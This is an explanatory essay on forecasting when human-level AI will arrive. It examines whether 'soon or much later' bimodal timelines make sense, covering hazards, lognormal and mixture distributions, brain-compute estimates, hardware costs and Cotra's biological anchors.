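# Will human-level AI come very soon, much later, or in between?

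## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters disagree about the date by decades, and commentators usually sort them into those with short timelines and those with long ones. Some forecasters fit neither label because they expect human-level AI either within a few years or only after a long delay, and think the years between are less likely. The question is whether the evidence supports this view.

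The answer matters to anyone who has to plan, because a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Suppose Ana and Ben both name 2039 as the year by which human-level AI is as likely as not to exist. Ana expects it to arrive around then. Ben thinks it will arrive either before 2032 or after 2046, and considers the two equally likely. A government that trusted Ana could use the next five years to prepare. If it trusted Ben, it would want emergency measures ready now, along with institutions that could last through decades of waiting.

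### How to read a timeline

Careful forecasters state a timeline as a probability distribution. They divide 100% between the years in which human-level AI might arrive and the possibility that it never does. Here are Ana's and Ben's distributions, with invented numbers.

| Period | Ana: in this period | Ana: by its end | Ana: in this period, if not before | Ben: in this period | Ben: by its end | Ben: in this period, if not before |
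|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 35% | 28% | 5% | 47% | 9% |
| 2037–2041 | 30% | 65% | 46% | 6% | 53% | 11% |
| 2042–2046 | 15% | 80% | 43% | 7% | 60% | 15% |
| 2047 onwards, or never | 20% | – | – | 40% | – | – |

The early years are 2027 to 2031, the middle years are 2032 to 2046, and the late years are 2047 onward, including the possibility that human-level AI never arrives. Ana gives a 70% probability that it arrives in the middle years, and Ben gives 18%.

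Probability density is the share of the total probability that falls in each year, as seen from today. Ben's 42% on the early years averages a little over 8% a year, and his 18% on the middle years averages about 1% a year. The middle period is three times as long as the early one, so a forecaster who gave both the same total would give the average middle year a third of the density of the average early year. The late period has no end, so Ben's 40% there could mean a sharp rise in density in the 2050s or a low density spread over several centuries.

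Adding up the probabilities for each period from the top gives the cumulative probability, the chance that human-level AI exists by the end of a given year. The median is the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Ana's and Ben's medians both fall about halfway through 2037–2041, although Ben gives that whole period a probability of only 6%.

The hazard is the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before that year. The "if not before" columns give the same chance for five-year periods. If human-level AI has not arrived by the start of 2032, 58 of Ben's 100 points remain, and 5 of those 58, or 9%, are in 2032–2036. His yearly hazard drops from about 10% to about 2%, while Ana's rises from 2% to 6%. If they had learned nothing else at the start of 2032, Ana would move her median only about a year later, to 2040, while Ben would move his past 2046.

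A forecaster can also build a timeline from hazards. If the hazards for the coming years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of reaching the end of year n without human-level AI is (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ). Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains an older forecast of this kind by Tom Davidson. He deliberately used very little information: roughly, how long people have tried to build such a system, how much they have put into it, and that they have not yet succeeded. His central estimate was an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036.

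Published forecasts seldom include all of these figures. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave three cumulative probabilities in *AI Timelines* in 2021 for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Readers have to subtract to get his probabilities for separate periods, which are a little under 40% for 2036 to 2060 and about a third for after 2100 or never.

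In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows how misleading a single number can be. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a well-known advocate of early dates, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his forecast ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

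Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. In November 2026, he and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. That milestone is narrower than the one on the curve Ord used, so comparing the two dates doesn't show how far Kokotajlo's forecast moved.

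Ord's own median is 2038, and he uses his wide distribution to judge long projects. A book takes about five years to have any influence, and he sees a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world in that time, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the same calculation, a five-year project keeps 90% of its value for Ana and 58% for Ben. Ben might still start it if the benefits in the late years were large enough, but he would also want a project under way that brings benefits sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes arrival in 2027 much more seriously than Ord does, asks for something similar. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls a plan bad if it needs more time than arrival in 2027 would allow, and also bad if it fails when AI doesn't arrive that year.

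### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work people do, about as well and as cheaply. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they set quite different requirements for it. In *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*, Ord says one of the mistakes he sees most often is that people use the same words to forecast very different things.

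Under a loose enough definition, human-level AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. More than a fifth said that such a system already exists. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the definition of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and in *My AI Opinions* he gives it an even chance by 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, uses a stricter definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports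 that the panel's median forecast is 2050.

The dates get later as the definitions get stricter, but they also come from different people, who might disagree even if they shared a definition. A better test varies the definition within the same population. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors at the main AI conferences, asks some of them when unaided AI will "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others about "full automation of labor", when for any occupation someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest round the date for a 50% chance was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

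A stricter standard cannot explain that 56-year gap. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job. If anything, the occupations question should have the earlier date. One explanation is that respondents hear "automation" and think of employers replacing their staff. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) read the question this way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report that language models largely drafted, writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording does not support this reading, because the question is only whether someone could build the machines, but some respondents may have misread it the same way. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors do not know why the gap is so large. Whatever the cause, a change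 of phrasing moved the median from the middle years well into the late ones.

Forecasters who agree on a definition may still be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it spreads into ordinary products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. How long the stages take is disputed. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before it brought gains across whole sectors, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Alexander gives even odds that less than ten years will separate AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that actually does half of them. A date for human-level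 AI is a date for the capability, so anyone who reads it as a date for mass unemployment will be early, perhaps by a decade.

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones defined by work inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the "Automated Coder" milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Neither definition requires the AI to do a lawyer's or an accountant's work.

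A forecast is hard to score without a clear definition. The investor Nathan Benaich closed his *State of AI Report 2026* with the forecast "AGI 2027" and, as Lee points out, gave no definition by which anyone could score it a year later. But Ord, answering a reader who wanted something measurable, sees a problem with exact definitions too. If the threshold is AI able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, the date depends heavily on the last few jobs. People may keep some of these for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with when the world changes. Ord accepts a vaguer threshold so that he can forecast what he cares about. That vagueness makes forecasts harder to compare, and a difference of a few years between two medians may come from the definitions alone.

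### Compute and algorithmic progress

Many arguments about the date depend on compute, meaning computing resources. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A processor's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while the work that goes into a model is measured in total FLOP. Writers easily confuse the two. For example, Sarma and colleagues describe training compute as operations per second.

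Developers need compute to train a model, which is the long process that produces it, and then to run it each time somebody uses it. Training compute is measured as a total, in FLOP, and running compute as a rate, in FLOP/s. As an invented example, suppose a company has 100,000 processors that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s together. Training a model on them for 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, takes 10²⁷ FLOP. If one copy of the model then needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to work at a human pace, the same processors can run 10,000 copies at once. A company may therefore have ample hardware to run a human-level model but far too little to train one.

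Forecasters count quantities like these in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten, because they vary so widely. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP is an increase of three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold. That takes six years if training compute grows tenfold every two years, but about twenty if it only doubles every two years. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2027, developers would reach 10²⁷ in 2033 at the first rate and around 2047 at the second. The growth rate therefore matters a lot to anyone who thinks compute is the main obstacle to human-level AI.

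Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. Forecasters often combine it with hardware as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. A developer who uses ten times the training compute, with methods that need only a third as much for the same result, has thirty times the effective compute. Lifland and colleagues estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires and then when a company will have it, but the requirement is hard to estimate. They first derived it from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By August 2026 they were saying that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now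 prefer to work from how much AI already speeds up software engineers. Forecasting with effective compute also assumes that existing kinds of method would reach human level if developers scaled them far enough. If AI needs a new kind of method, forecasters can't use effective compute to predict when it will arrive.

The case for "soon or much later" draws mostly on these quantities. Training compute has grown too fast for the growth to last, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sums up as "this decade or bust". The researcher Carl Shulman argues that developers are now moving quickly through the amounts of compute that human-level AI might plausibly need. Others argue that existing hardware is already enough, so the date depends on ideas that could come next year or decades from now. Another argument is that AI will soon speed up its own research, so human-level AI will come sooner instead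 of in the middle years.

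## What a two-peaked forecast is, and what is mistaken for one

People who expect human-level AI "soon or much later" may mean different things. Taken literally, the phrase describes a bimodal forecast, in which the probability density peaks early, falls, and then rises to a second peak, which can be higher or lower than the first. At least one year must therefore be less likely than both an earlier year and a later one.

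Ben's forecast is bimodal. His density rises slightly through the middle years, and because the total probability cannot exceed 100%, it must eventually stop rising and form a second peak. His 40% on the late years would not be enough to show a second peak, because it may include "never", which is not a year in which a curve can peak.

Four other claims sound much the same:

- The forecast is front-loaded, with one early peak and a long tail.
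- The hazard falls sharply once the early years have passed.
- The early years and the late years each hold more probability than the middle years. Call this a light middle.
- Forecasters disagree, so that their average has two peaks although no individual forecast does.

### Why a falling hazard gives only one peak

Suppose a forecaster puts the hazard at 8% a year from 2027 to 2031 and at 2% a year after that. The chance of reaching the end of 2031 without human-level AI is 0.92⁵, or about 66%, which leaves 34% for the early years. If it hasn't arrived by then, the chance that it also doesn't arrive in the fifteen middle years is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. Multiplying the two gives 49% for the late years, and the remaining 17% falls in the middle years.

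This forecast has only one peak, although "soon or much later" seems a fair description of it, since the middle period is three times as long as the early one and holds half as much probability. The probability for each year falls from 8% in 2027 to 5.7% in 2031, drops to 1.3% in 2032, and then shrinks a little every year, reaching 1.0% in 2046. The late years hold 49% only because there are so many of them. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, the most likely single year for it is 2032.

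The density in a given year is the hazard for that year multiplied by the chance of getting that far. It rises from year n to year n + 1 only if

hₙ₊₁ > hₙ / (1 − hₙ).

When the hazard is 2%, the next year's hazard has to be above 2.04% for the density to rise. A hazard that stays level or falls can therefore never produce a second peak. Suppose a second forecaster agrees with the first about every year up to 2046 but thinks the hazard will jump to 6% in 2047 and stay there. The totals for the three periods are still 34%, 17% and 49%, but the density rises from 1.0% in 2046 to 2.9% in 2047, so this forecast has two peaks. The difference would matter to a government in 2040, because the second forecaster would tell it to prepare for the jump, while the first would tell it to expect more of the same.

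*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Tsvi and Abram, contains an example of a falling hazard. Abram gave a probability of about 60% by 2030. Tsvi asked whether Abram's yearly probability would drop a lot if those years passed without success, or stay the same, as if he were drawing once a year from an urn in which 10% of the balls stand for success. Abram answered that for AI able to do almost anything better than humans, the yearly chance "plummets" after 2030. His reasons included that spending on computing clusters could not keep growing at its current pace and that failure by then would be evidence against present methods.

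Abram's point about evidence means that a forecaster's hazard can fall even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose a forecaster gives even chances to a constant hazard of 15% a year and a constant hazard of 1%. Her hazard for 2027 is 8%. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2032, she will have moved towards the lower figure, and her hazard will be about 5.5%. If it still hasn't arrived by 2047, her hazard will be 1.6%. Her forecast today puts 30% on the early years, 27% on the middle years and 43% on the late years, so it has a light middle. It still has only one peak, because the curve for each hazard falls from the first year onwards, and so does their average. Abram describes his own timelines as split into a shorter and a longer scenario, but a forecaster can hold two scenarios without having a two-peaked forecast.

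### How far the answer depends on the period boundaries

Whether a forecast has a light middle depends partly on where the periods begin and end. The table compares the forecast whose hazard drops from 8% to 2% with Tsvi's urn, whose hazard is always 10%.

| Hazard | Early period | Middle period | Early | Middle | Late | Light middle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, then 2% from 2032 | 2027–2031 | 2032–2046 | 34% | 17% | 49% | Yes |
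| 8%, then 2% from 2032 | 2027–2029 | 2030–2046 | 22% | 29% | 49% | No |
| 8%, then 2% from 2032 | 2027–2031 | 2032–2071 | 34% | 37% | 29% | No |
| 10% throughout | 2027–2031 | 2032–2046 | 41% | 47% | 12% | No |
| 10% throughout | 2027–2031 | 2032–2036 | 41% | 24% | 35% | Yes |

The first forecast loses its light middle if the early period ends two years sooner. The urn has a light middle if the middle period lasts five years instead of fifteen, although nothing about the urn makes the 2030s special. If the periods are equally long, any constant hazard below about 13% produces a light middle, so finding one would mean very little.

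A middle period of fifteen years is a harder test, and no constant hazard can pass it. The early years hold more probability than the middle years only if the hazard is above 11%, and the late years do only if it is below 5%. If 2032 to 2046 holds less probability than either the early or the late years, the hazard must therefore change over time, but the density may still never rise again.

A bar chart that groups all later years into one last bar can make that bar tall even where the density has no peak. The online exercise *forecasting thread ai timelines* grouped years this way: participants gave a probability for each interval up to 2100, and one remaining category combined everything later with "never". Drawn in five-year bars up to 2046, with one bar for everything later, the forecast with the falling hazard has heights of 34%, 6%, 6%, 5% and 49%, and Ben's has 42%, 5%, 6%, 7% and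 40%. The two charts look almost the same, but only Ben's forecast has a second peak in the underlying density, and the evidence for it is the small rise from 5% to 7%.

### The lognormal shape, and what a log axis does to it

The standard front-loaded curve is the lognormal. A waiting time is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. If t is the number of years from the start of 2027, and ln t has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the median waiting time is e^μ and the density has a single peak, which always comes earlier, at e^(μ − σ²). Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes a front-loaded forecast when he calls timelines "very lognormal" and explains "this decade or bust" as a lower probability per year afterwards.

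A lognormal forecast can put less probability on the middle years than on the early or late ones, depending on its spread. With a median of ten years and σ = 1, the peak comes in 2030, and the early, middle and late years hold 24%, 51% and 24% of the probability. Raising σ to 2 with the same median makes the forecast much less certain, moves the peak to the first three months of 2027, and changes the shares to 36%, 27% and 36%. So a forecaster can arrive at "soon or much later" just by becoming less sure of the date, without any view about what might happen in the 2030s.

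Forecasters often draw these curves on a logarithmic time axis, where each doubling of the wait takes up the same width. This changes the shape. Let f(t) be the density per calendar year and g(x) the density per unit of x = ln t. Any stretch of time must hold the same probability on both axes, so g(x) dx = f(t) dt. Since dx = dt/t,

g(ln t) = t × f(t), and f(t) = g(ln t) / t.

Switching to a log axis multiplies the density by the waiting time, which raises the later part of the curve. The lognormal with σ = 2 becomes a symmetrical bell whose peak, at ten years, is in the middle years. On the calendar axis, the same forecast's density has been falling for almost a decade by that point.

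A log axis can also create a second peak. The next table splits the forecast whose hazard drops from 8% to 2% into intervals that each cover one doubling of the wait.

| Years from the start of 2027 | Probability in this stretch | Average per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 2.5 | 9% | 7.1% |
| 2.5 to 5 | 15% | 6.1% |
| 5 to 10 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 10 to 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 20 to 40 | 16% | 0.8% |
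| 40 to 80 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 80 to 160 | 12% | 0.1% |

The probabilities for the doublings rise, dip and rise again, while the average probability per calendar year only falls. Drawn as a smooth curve on the log axis, this forecast has two peaks of almost equal height, at five years and at about fifty, and drops to a quarter of that height between them. The later peak is that high because the stretch from 40 to 80 years contains eight times as many years as the stretch from 5 to 10, not because any year in the 2070s is more likely than a year in the 2030s.

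A claim about which years are less likely should rest on a forecast plotted by calendar year. A forecast plotted by compute has to be converted first, by multiplying the probability per order of magnitude by the number of orders of magnitude that developers cover in each year.

### When two scenarios make two peaks

A forecaster can get a real second peak by mixing scenarios. She draws one curve for each scenario, weights each curve by how likely she thinks that scenario is, and adds them. The result has two peaks only if the curves are far enough apart relative to their widths.

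In the simplest case, where two normal curves have equal weight and the same standard deviation, their sum has two peaks if and only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, as Schilling, Watkins and Watkins show in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (2002). The proof depends on how the curves bend at the point halfway between the means. A normal curve bends downwards, like the top of a hill, within one standard deviation of its mean, and upwards, like the side of a bowl, beyond that. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the halfway point is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upwards there and so does their sum. By symmetry the sum is also level there, so the halfway point is the bottom of a dip. If the means are closer together, both curves bend downwards there, and the halfway point is the top of a single peak. At exactly two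 standard deviations, the top is very flat, as *How flat is a normal mixture on top?* (2022) illustrates.

Suppose a forecaster thinks two scenarios are equally likely, one centred on 2040 and the other on 2055. If each has a standard deviation of eight years, the means are slightly less than two standard deviations apart, and the combined forecast has one peak around 2047, which is not the most likely date in either scenario. If each has a standard deviation of five years, the means are three standard deviations apart, and the density halfway between them is 36% lower than at the peaks. A dip appears once the means are more than two standard deviations apart, but at first it is so shallow that it would hardly affect anyone's plans.

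Combining two distinct groups produces two peaks less easily than most people expect. Several statistics textbooks used the heights of men and women as their example of a bimodal distribution. Schilling and colleagues checked this example against American survey data for people in their twenties and found that the average man was 5.2 inches taller than the average woman. Two peaks would have required a gap of about 6 inches, so the combined curve has only one peak.

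When the two scenarios have unequal weights, their curves must be further apart to produce two peaks. A forecaster who gives one scenario 70% and the other 30% needs a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations if the curves are equally wide. If the widths also differ, the weights alone can determine whether there are two peaks. *The Modes of a Mixture of Two Normal Distributions* (Sitek, 2016) gives an example in which one curve is twice as wide as the other. The mixture has two peaks when the wider curve has 40% of the weight, but only one when it has 85%.

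Unequal widths are to be expected in AI forecasts, because the date is much less certain if human-level AI is far off than if it is close. For example, a forecast might give equal weight to an early scenario centred on 2030, with a standard deviation of two years, and a late one centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of fifteen. Its density is about 10% a year in 2030, falls to 0.9% in 2037 and rises to 1.3% in 2050. This forecast is bimodal, but its second peak is much lower and broader than its first.

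Even that hump depends on the shape of the late scenario. A bell curve centred on 2050 implies that, if the early scenario is wrong, human-level AI is less likely to arrive in the 2030s than around 2050. A forecaster might believe this because she thinks some necessary piece of work will take decades. But if she thinks the missing piece has the same small chance of being found each year until it is found (a constant hazard), the density of her late scenario falls from the start and the second peak disappears.

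### When the two peaks belong to different people

Averaging the forecasts in a survey can produce two peaks even when each respondent's own forecast has only one. If one forecaster expects human-level AI around 2030, another expects it around 2055, and both are fairly confident, the average of their curves dips in the early 2040s. Neither forecaster thinks those years are less likely than the years on both sides.

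Ord's *Broad Timelines* compares forecasts made in 2023 by Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were very different, but all three curves had the same skewed shape with a single peak, and they overlapped a lot. Such overlap makes separate peaks less likely in the average, for the same reason that wide curves make them less likely in a mixture.

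Ord adds that one could do a lot worse than adopt a mixture of the three views. Anyone who does this makes the average their own forecast, so a disagreement between people can become one person's two-peaked timeline. Abram comes close to this. He says his median is decades away when he has recently been talking with Tsvi, and only a few years away when he has been talking with Kokotajlo. If he gave each of them half the weight, he might well end up with two peaks. He would then have a dip because he did not know whom to trust, and he would have no separate evidence that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive in those years.

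Survey charts can also show peaks that come from how people answer. Schilling and colleagues describe a 1914 photograph of 175 students standing in columns by height. The columns form two peaks, even though all the students were men. In a later class, students reported their own heights, and the chart had a spike at exactly six feet, probably because slightly shorter men rounded up. Forecasters may similarly favour round years such as 2030, 2040 and 2050. Wide bars, on the other hand, can hide a real dip.

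### What each argument for "soon or much later" would have to establish

An argument for two peaks needs a reason why the hazard would rise again after a quiet period. Most reasons for expecting human-level AI soon don't provide one, because they concern only the early years.

If existing hardware is already enough, and a sufficient idea is about equally likely to come in any year if it hasn't come already, then human-level AI is not especially unlikely to arrive in the middle years. Anyone arguing from hardware to "soon or much later" must also show that this yearly chance is high now and will fall.

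The arguments about compute are meant to show that the hazard will fall. A falling hazard produces a light middle only if the fall is large. For example, if the hazard is 8% a year until the end of 2031 and then drops to a constant level, that level has to be below about 4.5% a year. A second peak would need something else, such as a later return to fast growth.

Doubt about whether present methods are enough is the most direct reason for a forecast to have two peaks, because it creates two scenarios, one in which they are enough and one in which a new idea is needed. The forecast will have two peaks only if the second scenario has its own late peak, far enough from the early one to be distinct.

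AI-assisted research would bring forward the arrival of human-level AI. This lowers the probability of arrival in the middle years when it moves arrivals from the 2030s to before 2032, but raises it when it moves them from the 2050s to the 2040s. Anyone who argues from this to a two-peaked forecast has to show that the first effect is larger. Published forecasts can show whether anyone expects two peaks only if they give each forecaster's probabilities for short periods of equal length.

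## How much hardware human-level AI needs, and how much exists

People who claim that existing hardware is already enough for human-level AI may mean any of four things:

- An existing computer could run a human-level system at human speed, if someone had the software.
- It could do so for no more than it costs to employ a person.
- A developer could train such a system on existing computers with methods that researchers already know.
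- A developer could train one on existing computers with the best methods anyone could find.

Forecasters who think only ideas are missing rely on the claims about running and about the best possible methods. Those who expect developers to succeed just by building larger models need the claim about known methods, which is much harder to support. The evidence for all four claims starts from the human brain, the only system that certainly does human intellectual work.

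### How much computing a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any task a brain performs. He consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and compared several estimation methods.

The most common way to estimate how much computation would match the brain's is to count synaptic events. Neurons signal to each other by sending electrical spikes across junctions called synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second on average, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can reproduce with one addition, or one floating-point operation (FLOP). Modeling learning and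 the precise timing of signals may take more. At 100 FLOP per event, the top of the range rises to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because he could compare it with programs that did similar work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated that a retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 10⁹ instructions a second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converts this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The scaling is the weak step, since the rest of the brain may not do the same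 kind of work as the retina. Carlsmith also mentions newer models of retinal neurons that imply higher figures.

AI Impacts compared brains with computers on communication rather than arithmetic, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. Carlsmith reports that the group estimated a brain's performance at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The computers in its sample achieved about 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the same ratio holds for brains, a brain performs roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That estimate is too high if brains do more communication relative to computation than computers do.

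The estimates from these three methods span more than four orders of magnitude, and other published estimates go much higher. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about facts, such as how often spikes reach each synapse. Earlier writers often assumed 10 or even 100 a second. Carlsmith prefers a lower rate because, according to a 2003 calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Modelling choices also add to the spread. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second.

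The highest figures are for emulating a brain, which means copying its workings and not just its abilities. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates, which Carlsmith reports, run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. An AI developer does not need such a copy. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. Counting its bricks would show how many are enough to cross the river, but a better builder might need fewer.

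One objection is that brains may compute in ways that a count of FLOP leaves out. They are noisy and chemical, and cells other than neurons may take part in the processing. Carlsmith replies that his question requires only that some number of FLOP/s be enough to do the same tasks, not that the brain perform anything like a FLOP. He adds that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model can ignore everything else. But predicting those signals could take a lot of computing. Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

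Allowing for such surprises, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. If Carlsmith's plausible range is right, a computer fast enough to run a human-level system has existed for years.

Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory, and it must move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store the 10,000 terabytes of data describing its connections, so his program had to regenerate them at every step. A more efficient system might need much less memory. But Carlsmith's figures assume adequate memory and communication, so they are not enough on their own to establish that any particular machine would work.

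### What a brain's worth of hardware costs

Human-level AI, as defined here, has to be about as cheap as people. In 2015, Grace worked out the cost of running hardware that matched several estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec's estimate came to about $3 an hour, and an estimate of 10¹⁶ from the futurist Ray Kurzweil came to $1,000 an hour. The most detailed brain emulation she considered would have cost $1 trillion an hour.

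AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) turned this comparison into a forecast. Let H be the FLOP/s that a dollar must buy for hardware to be as cheap as a person, C the FLOP/s that a dollar buys today, and R the factor by which this improves each year. After T years a dollar buys C × Rᵀ. Setting that equal to H and solving for T gives

T = log(H/C) / log(R).

To calculate H, AI Impacts used its own estimate that the brain performs 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It assumed that a person costs $100 an hour and that a computer lasts about three years. At that rate, three years of round-the-clock work costs $2.6 million, so that sum must buy one brain's worth of FLOP/s. H is therefore between 4 and 130 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, while cheap hardware in 2017 supplied 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹. The improvement factor R was 1.16 at the recent pace of a tenfold improvement every sixteen years, and 1.78 at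 the long-run pace of a tenfold improvement every four years.

The result was −14 to 41 years, or 2003 to 2058. Both ends use the slow rate of 1.16. With 1.78, the range would have been −3 to 11 years, or 2014 to 2028, so much of the width came from uncertainty about hardware prices rather than about the brain. AI Impacts also ran the calculation with full probability distributions, once with its own brain estimate and once with a much wider set of estimates. It weighted the first 60% and the second 40%, and found a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later.

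Newer prices narrow the range. Carlsmith puts the price of a V100, a processor that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at about $10,000, so in 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A good choice for the rate of improvement is the forecast in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, which makes R about 1.32. Scott Alexander judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) that this forecast had been close. At that rate a dollar now buys about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. With the same range for H, the formula gives −9 to 3 years, or 2017 to about 2030.

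The next table applies this extrapolated price to different estimates of the brain's computing power. Hardware costs the same as a person at $2.6 million.

| FLOP/s needed | Where the figure comes from | Cost of hardware, late 2026 | Years until it costs $2.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | $19,000 | Already passed |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | $1.9 million | Already passed |
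| 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | Top of AI Impacts' range | $6 million | 3 |
| 10¹⁸ | Emulation that models each neuron's spikes | $19 million | 7 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith: under 10% chance of needing more | $19 billion | 32 |

These costs cover the processors but not the electricity or the building, and they assume that the processors always run at full speed. At this rate of improvement, hardware would take about six years longer to undercut a worker who costs $20 an hour than one who costs $100. None of this matters much if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, since the hardware is then more than a hundred times cheaper than the person. If matching the brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, computers will not be cheap enough until the late 2050s.

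### What it takes to train a human-level system

Before a computer can run a human-level system, someone has to create the system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as great an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, ranging from a human lifetime to the whole of evolution.

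The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. Cotra assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting only the first ten years of life gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The total depends far more on the estimate of the brain's computing speed than on the number of years counted, because Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives lifetime totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

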